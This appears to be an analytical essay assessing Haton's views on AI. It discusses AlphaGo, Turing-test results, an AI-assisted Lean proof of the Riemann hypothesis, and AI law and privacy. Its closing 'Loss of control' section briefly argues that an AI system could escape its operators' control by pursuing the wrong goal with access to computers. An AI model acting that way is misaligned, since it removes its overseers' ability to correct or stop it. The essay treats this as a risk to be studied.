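"Retain" is the weakest word in the argument. A system that only stored its examples would fail on every new case, and learned models are useful because they handle new cases. Haton's best reply would be that a model can do this by learning regularities in the data, without building the "mental model of reality" that comes first in his definition of intelligence. It would then fail where those regularities stop, as the recognisers trained on native speakers did with foreign accents. That worry is reasonable, but it has to be tested system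 by system, and the chapter includes no test to distinguish a model that understands from one that only retains.

### What AlphaGo combines

AlphaGo is the book's main example for this conclusion. Chess offers 20 possible first moves and go offers 361, so no program can examine all the continuations. It is also hard to tell who is ahead midway through a game of go. As Haton and colleagues describe it, AlphaGo played a very large number of fast, random games to the end and scored each position by the average result of the games that passed through it. If the program won 60 of 100 random games through one position and 45 of 100 through another, it would rate the move leading to the first position higher. Neural networks, trained partly by trial and error, complemented this search. The book calls the result a fine example of numerical AI (the networks) and symbolic AI (the search through a tree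 of moves) working together.

AlphaGo is good evidence for coupling approaches but poor evidence for a return to modelling human thought. Its symbolic part contains the rules of go and a search procedure, not a master's written-out strategy. The 2017 version that Prade and Haton cite kept the tree search but learned entirely from games against itself.

Haton's own field, speech recognition, is a harder case for him because end-to-end networks replaced systems that combined Markov models with deep networks. Symbolic methods seem to last best where they are used to search or check, and to become less common where they supply knowledge that a model could learn from data.

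### Generalist models and the Turing test

The 2023 edition had a single chapter on generative models, which produce new text or images. The 2026 edition has a whole part on them, including a new chapter on large language models, and adds chapters on education and data. The authors seem to have revised some passages more thoroughly than others, because the new preface is inconsistent with the first chapter.

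According to the preface, models are becoming generalists with many applications, and some even solve problems that had resisted humans and make scientific discoveries. Chapter 1 still equates current systems with weak AI, limited to the speciality for which their makers trained them. The preface is right on this point and the chapter is out of date, because a model that drafts reports, writes love poems and answers questions about law is not restricted to one field. The authors could say that a generalist model without awareness or emotion is still not strong AI, but it would not fit their definition of weak AI either.

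The same chapter states that no program has yet fooled an interrogator for long enough to pass the Turing test, in which a person questions a human and a machine by text and has to tell them apart. The most recent chatbot work it cites there is from 2018. It also quotes Alan Turing's 1950 forecast that within about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes.

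Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this experiment with 126 students and 158 paid online participants. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. The researchers told some models to play a shy 19-year-old who likes internet culture and writes in short, slangy messages. Subtracting each system's success rate from 100% gives the figure that Turing's forecast concerns:

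| System | Judged human (%) | Correct identifications (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73 | 27 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56 | 44 |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38 | 62 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36 | 64 |
| ELIZA (1960s program) | 23 | 77 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21 | 79 |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 convinced interrogators far more often than the real people did. Without it, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 still met Turing's 70% mark overall, but narrowly missed it among the students, who shared a campus with the human witnesses.

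The book's sentence still holds only if "long enough" means longer than five minutes. That reading is fair, since half of Jones and Bergen's conversations had eight messages or fewer, and they suggest that longer tests or expert judges might be more demanding. But the book gives no length, and the forecast it quotes specifies five minutes.

But passing the test does little to refute the charge of "retaining without understanding". Interrogators mostly made small talk, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs that a witness was human. The test had come to measure how human a system seems, and ELIZA, which searches for keywords and understands nothing, still passed for human in almost a quarter of its games.

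### How long is the road?

Chapter 1 concludes that the road to a truly intelligent machine is still long. A much harder test of that judgement came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

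A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the code proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written programs had checked the proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reported that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

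The first consequence for Haton's argument is that "retain" no longer works as a general description, because nobody had a proof for Claude to retain. Alpöge guided the work, but *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

"Brute force" is somewhat better supported. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador likens Claude's approach to Deep Blue's deep search and writes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. But Zador is not a mathematician, and the proof's size is weak evidence of brute force. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge admitted to inflating the length as a joke and thought most of it was probably unnecessary.

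The proof also shows that "explaining one's reasoning" can mean either spelling out every step or conveying the ideas behind them. Every step is explicit, more so than in any expert system, and a machine can verify all of them. Yet Alpöge released no paper to explain the ideas, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, whom McBurnett quotes, remarked a few days later that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must give people insight to count as one. That redefines the word, and the theorem is still proved. But the insight they ask for is close to what Haton misses in learned models. The rules of a 1980s expert system were both checkable and readable because there were few of them, whereas a proof of this size is checkable but not readable.

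Of his views, the case for combining approaches gains the most support from this result. A learned model produced the argument and a logical system checked it, so the result joins the two traditions much as AlphaGo did. Haton and colleagues had written that logical theorem proving was no longer in the foreground of AI, but it has since returned. But here too, the symbolic part checks the argument and does not model how a mathematician thinks.

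Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment when they realised that AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind of mental work. In its capacities to learn, solve problems and communicate, AI now looks much closer to strong AI than the book suggests. The remaining time is also hard to forecast. Zador recalls that in October 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao thought the hypothesis was beyond current AI and expected humans and machines to make further progress together around 2050. The proof came five weeks later. However, proving a theorem cannot show whether a machine could ever have the awareness and emotions that Haton and his co-authors require of strong AI.

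## Law, privacy and ethics in his public work

Haton's complaint that learned models cannot provide explanations for their output also matters legally, since people may want to contest decisions based on these models. He lectured on AI and law to the Lorraine academy of sciences in Nancy on 14 December 2019. In April 2020 he published an article on the subject in *Les Sciences et le droit*, a special issue of the academy's magazine, ALS Mag. Several lecture slides only name a problem, whereas the article often takes a position. In general, he argues that AI should serve and assist people, and that human law and ethics must limit its powers. He wants Europe to keep its lead in regulation without handicapping its own companies.

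### Software that predicts rulings

In the 1980s programmers wrote expert systems for law, turning legal expertise and past rulings into rules and decision trees. Haton recalls that this took specialists so long that the systems never spread widely, despite some success with contracts. Newer tools learn from the rulings themselves. The French company Case Law Analytics, for example, analyses thousands of decisions in a narrow field and estimates the probability of each possible outcome of a new case. If it gives a €50,000 claim a 40% chance of success and suing costs €5,000, the claim is worth €15,000 on average after costs, so a settlement offer of €20,000 looks attractive.

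Haton finds such tools promising but says they must become more reliable and less biased before anyone uses them routinely. For now he would use them only as decision aids for courts, lawyers and insurers. He would give the same limited role to two American programs: PSA, which helps judges decide whether to detain a defendant before trial, and COMPAS, which estimates whether an offender will commit another crime.

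Haton does not expect AI to replace lawyers, who will still have to deal with clients and plead in court. But he says a sharp fall in the least skilled jobs is inevitable, and that lawyers will need training to work with AI. His only figures come from a 2017 study, in which half of American law firms with over 1,000 employees used AI tools, compared with less than 10% of smaller firms. These figures measure adoption rather than job losses. His forecast also predates language models that can draft contracts, which can do more skilled work than the tools he had in mind.

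French law already restricted these tools when he spoke. A law of March 2019 made it a crime to reuse judges' names to analyse or predict how they rule. In the same year, a French call for projects invited research on the market for such software. Hyde and Veyre (2025), in *Droit et intelligence artificielle*, examined how to regulate it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes systems that help courts interpret facts or apply the law as high-risk, but generally not tools that only lawyers or insurers use to forecast rulings. Makers of high-risk systems must test and document them and design them for human oversight. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

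### A judge who always agrees

A program is hardest to describe as a decision aid when the judge routinely follows its prediction. Suppose judges have refused 60 of 100 similar claims and granted 40. The program predicts refusal with a probability of 60%, and a judge who always follows the more likely outcome refuses all of the next 100 claims. After retraining on all 200 cases, the program predicts refusal with a probability of 80%. Its predictions now come true more often, although nobody has looked into why 40 of the first 100 claimants won.

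Haton's conditions do not prevent this. The judge still formally makes every decision, but a more accurate program makes it more tempting to agree with it. Training would help if it taught judges when to disagree. Haton's demand for transparency is more useful. Marine Kettani, in remarks on AI in public services, argues that people must be able to understand a prediction to decide whether to follow it, and to contest it afterwards. The Council of Europe has also published a warning against treating the output of such tools as a norm, because it is only a partial and skewed picture of reality.

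Kettani accepts that these tools can reduce the sometimes extreme biases of individual officials, which is one reason to let judges use them. If one judge grants 70% of similar claims and a colleague grants 20%, a forecast could alert both to the gap. It would work just as well if they saw it only after each had written a provisional ruling with reasons. The principle that "AI should assist" therefore needs a procedure to protect the judge's independence, and Haton does not propose one.

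The law has begun to take into account more than who formally signs a decision. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. French data protection law forbids courts to base a ruling that assesses someone's behaviour on an automated evaluation of their personality. It would still be hard to prove that a judge who signs each ruling no longer exercises their own judgment.

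### Personal and medical data

Haton considers European data protection the most advanced in the world. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, an organisation must state why it collects personal data, collect no more than it needs, and let people see and correct what it holds. For example, a shop that asks for an address to deliver a parcel cannot simply use the address to train a credit-scoring model.

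He adds that the GDPR gives people the right to an explanation of decisions about them, which is one of his reasons for supporting research on models that can explain their results. The right is narrower than he suggests, because it mainly concerns fully automated decisions, and a separate EU directive covers police and criminal courts.

France announced the Health Data Hub in 2018 to pool records from hospitals, family doctors and other sources for research. Haton sees the benefit for medicine but calls anonymity fundamental, so that monitoring habits that affect health does not become a means of control. He also recognises that anonymising records can make them less useful for research. Removing names is not enough, because a date of birth, a postcode and the date of an operation may together identify one patient. Replacing the date of birth with a ten-year age band hides the patient better,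 but makes the record useless for studying how a disease develops in infants.

Elsewhere in the article he mentions criticism of the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law that gives police broad access to personal data. He does not connect the law with the Health Data Hub, although critics of the Hub did because the Hub stored its data with Microsoft.

### Voices and faces

Haton, a specialist in speech recognition, calls voice assistants indiscreet in his slides. According to the article, they record the user's voice at each use to improve their models. The privacy problem thus comes partly from the reliance on recordings that made statistical speech recognition succeed. Haton points out that France's data protection authority, the CNIL, recognised voices and images as personal data as early as 1996.

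He finds images more worrying. He asserts, without giving evidence, that face recognition reduces crime and fraud, but he also says that using it to identify people threatens privacy. His examples mix two tasks. An airport gate or a payment app checks a face against one stored image, whereas a surveillance system may search for it among thousands. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in 10,000 comparisons, the gate will rarely make a false match, but a search through 100,000 faces will produce about ten for every passer-by.

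One slide includes the word "moratoire" without explanation, which does not establish that he wanted a moratorium. In the article he reports that California had just adopted a three-year moratorium, but he does not recommend one for France. The Californian law was narrower than he implies, covering only cameras carried by police officers, and it lapsed at the start of 2023.

Haton writes that Alicem, a French government app that used face recognition to create a digital identity, failed to respect the GDPR's requirement of free consent. The CNIL had raised the same objection, but France's highest administrative court rejected it in November 2020 because people could access the same services another way. The government replaced Alicem in 2022.

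Haton suggests judging future cases by the principle of proportionality, which requires a restriction of liberty to be suited to its aim, necessary and not excessive. The AI Act now applies similar reasoning. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing an imminent attack. It also bans most systems that infer emotions at work or school. Haton described the results of this technology as still modest.

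### Robots and driverless cars

Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, from a 1942 story, forbids a robot to harm a human being. Haton's slides contrast it with lethal robots, and his article explains that it offers little protection because it assumes that robots understand the world and are conscious. He is right about understanding, since a robot must recognise a person and predict what will hurt them, but it would not need to be conscious to do so. He lists robots' lethal power among the things that human law must limit, but does not say whether he would ban lethal robots.

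One slide raises concerns about the dignity and privacy of people assisted by companion robots. A camera that can detect a fall in the bathroom also films everything else that happens there. The article adds only that in 2017 the European Parliament recommended special rules for such robots.

The same resolution suggested a status of "electronic person", which would give robots rights and duties, including a duty to repair the damage they cause. Haton puts a question mark after the term on his slide. In the article he calls the resolution an interesting forerunner and, citing the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, suggests that the rights of Greek and Roman slaves might be a good basis for reflection. A Roman master could let a slave trade with a separate fund, and creditors could often claim only up to its value. A robot could have a similar fund, but its owner or maker would have to pay into it,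 so compulsory insurance would achieve much the same result. Haton never says he would grant robots the status. In October 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

He is more definite about driverless cars. He thinks five parties could be liable if one causes an accident: the manufacturer, the engineer who developed the driving system, the person who trained it, the owner and the person in the driver's seat. He expects them to share liability in proportions that the law has yet to define, and thinks compulsory insurance can continue. He considers criminal liability less novel because courts have already dealt with faults in automatic braking.

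To show the urgency, he writes that hundreds of thousands of experimental autonomous cars had already driven billions of kilometres. These figures are far too high for driverless prototypes. Waymo, Google's sister company, had driven only about 32 million kilometres on public roads by early 2020, so he was probably including ordinary cars with driver assistance.

French law has since settled part of the question. Under rules adopted in 2021, the person in the driver's seat is not criminally liable for what the car does while an approved automated system is properly in control, but the manufacturer can be if it is at fault. For injuries, a 1985 law already required the vehicle's insurer to compensate most victims quickly, whoever was to blame. The sharing that Haton predicted therefore takes place mainly between insurers and manufacturers, after the victim has been paid. A new EU directive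 on defective products, which covers goods placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes clear that software counts as a product.

### Scientific integrity and open science

The Université de Lorraine created a scientific integrity delegation on 1 December 2015 and asked Haton to set it up. In the university's 2017 press release *L'intégrité scientifique en action*, he said that France and Europe had catching up to do. He thought researchers were breaking the basic principles more often because of growing pressure over careers and funding. The university says in *Research integrity* that breaches are rare. They may be both rare and increasing, but Haton gave no figures for the increase.

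French research institutions must now appoint an integrity officer, whose duties are set out in the national research code, according to *Intégrité scientifique*, a guide from the French office for research integrity (Ofis). In a presentation at Poitiers, Kokoh (2023) dates the decree on the role to December 2021, almost six years after Haton began. The officer must be a qualified researcher and take no part in the institution's decision-making.

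In an investigation at Sorbonne University, for example, the officer and any outside experts declare their interests and promise confidentiality. They presume the accused is innocent and look for evidence on both sides. The officer then sends a report with proposals to the university president, who alone decides what to do. This resembles the division of work that Haton wants between software and judges, except that a human investigator can be asked to explain a recommendation. To help prevent misconduct, all doctoral students in Lorraine must now take training in research integrity.

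Haton also co-wrote an article on open science, the practice of making publications, data and research software freely available. *On sharing knowledge and fostering 'open science'* (Gelenbe, Brasseur and colleagues, 2021) appeared in the computing magazine *Ubiquity* and has nine authors, so it is hard to attribute any particular argument in it to him. In his own article on law, he describes a balance to strike between the innovation that open data encourage and their owners' interest in protecting them.

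His talk to the Lorraine academy on 11 December 2024 gives a good example of what sharing data can achieve. Haton (2024), in *Les prix Nobel de Physique et de Chimie 2024*, attributes the advances in protein research partly to the many sequences available in databases and the structures determined by experimental biologists. AlphaFold learned to make its predictions from such data, while David Baker's Rosetta program helps design new proteins. The slides list over 350,000 shapes predicted by AlphaFold2, a figure from 2021. AlphaFold's public database had passed 200 million by 2022.

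### Loss of control

The 2024 slides do not cover law or the control of AI. They end with that year's economics prize, awarded for work on institutions and prosperity, and a brief remark that technologies, including AI, affect our lives.

In ALS Mag in 2020, Haton wrote that the "singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI would surpass human intelligence, still seemed hardly credible. The fear that AI systems would escape human control and take power seemed to him "infondée" (unfounded). He gave no detailed argument for this, and he took the dangers of human misuse of personal data and armed robots more seriously. Doubts about the singularity don't rule out loss of control, because a system can escape its operators' control without surpassing them in every respect. It may be enough that it pursues the wrong goal and has access to the computers it needs.

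He made that judgement before generalist models became widely available. In the preface to their 2026 book, Haton and colleagues treat it as an open question whether the machine is overtaking us. They also write that people need to understand AI's basic concepts in order to trust it, much as Haton had linked public acceptance to trust in 2020. The book devotes 38 pages to the economic, data and ethical questions raised by AI, and then a separate chapter to whether strong AI is coming. Neither the 2020 article nor the 2024 slides discuss AI safety as a field of research, so they do not show his opinion of it.
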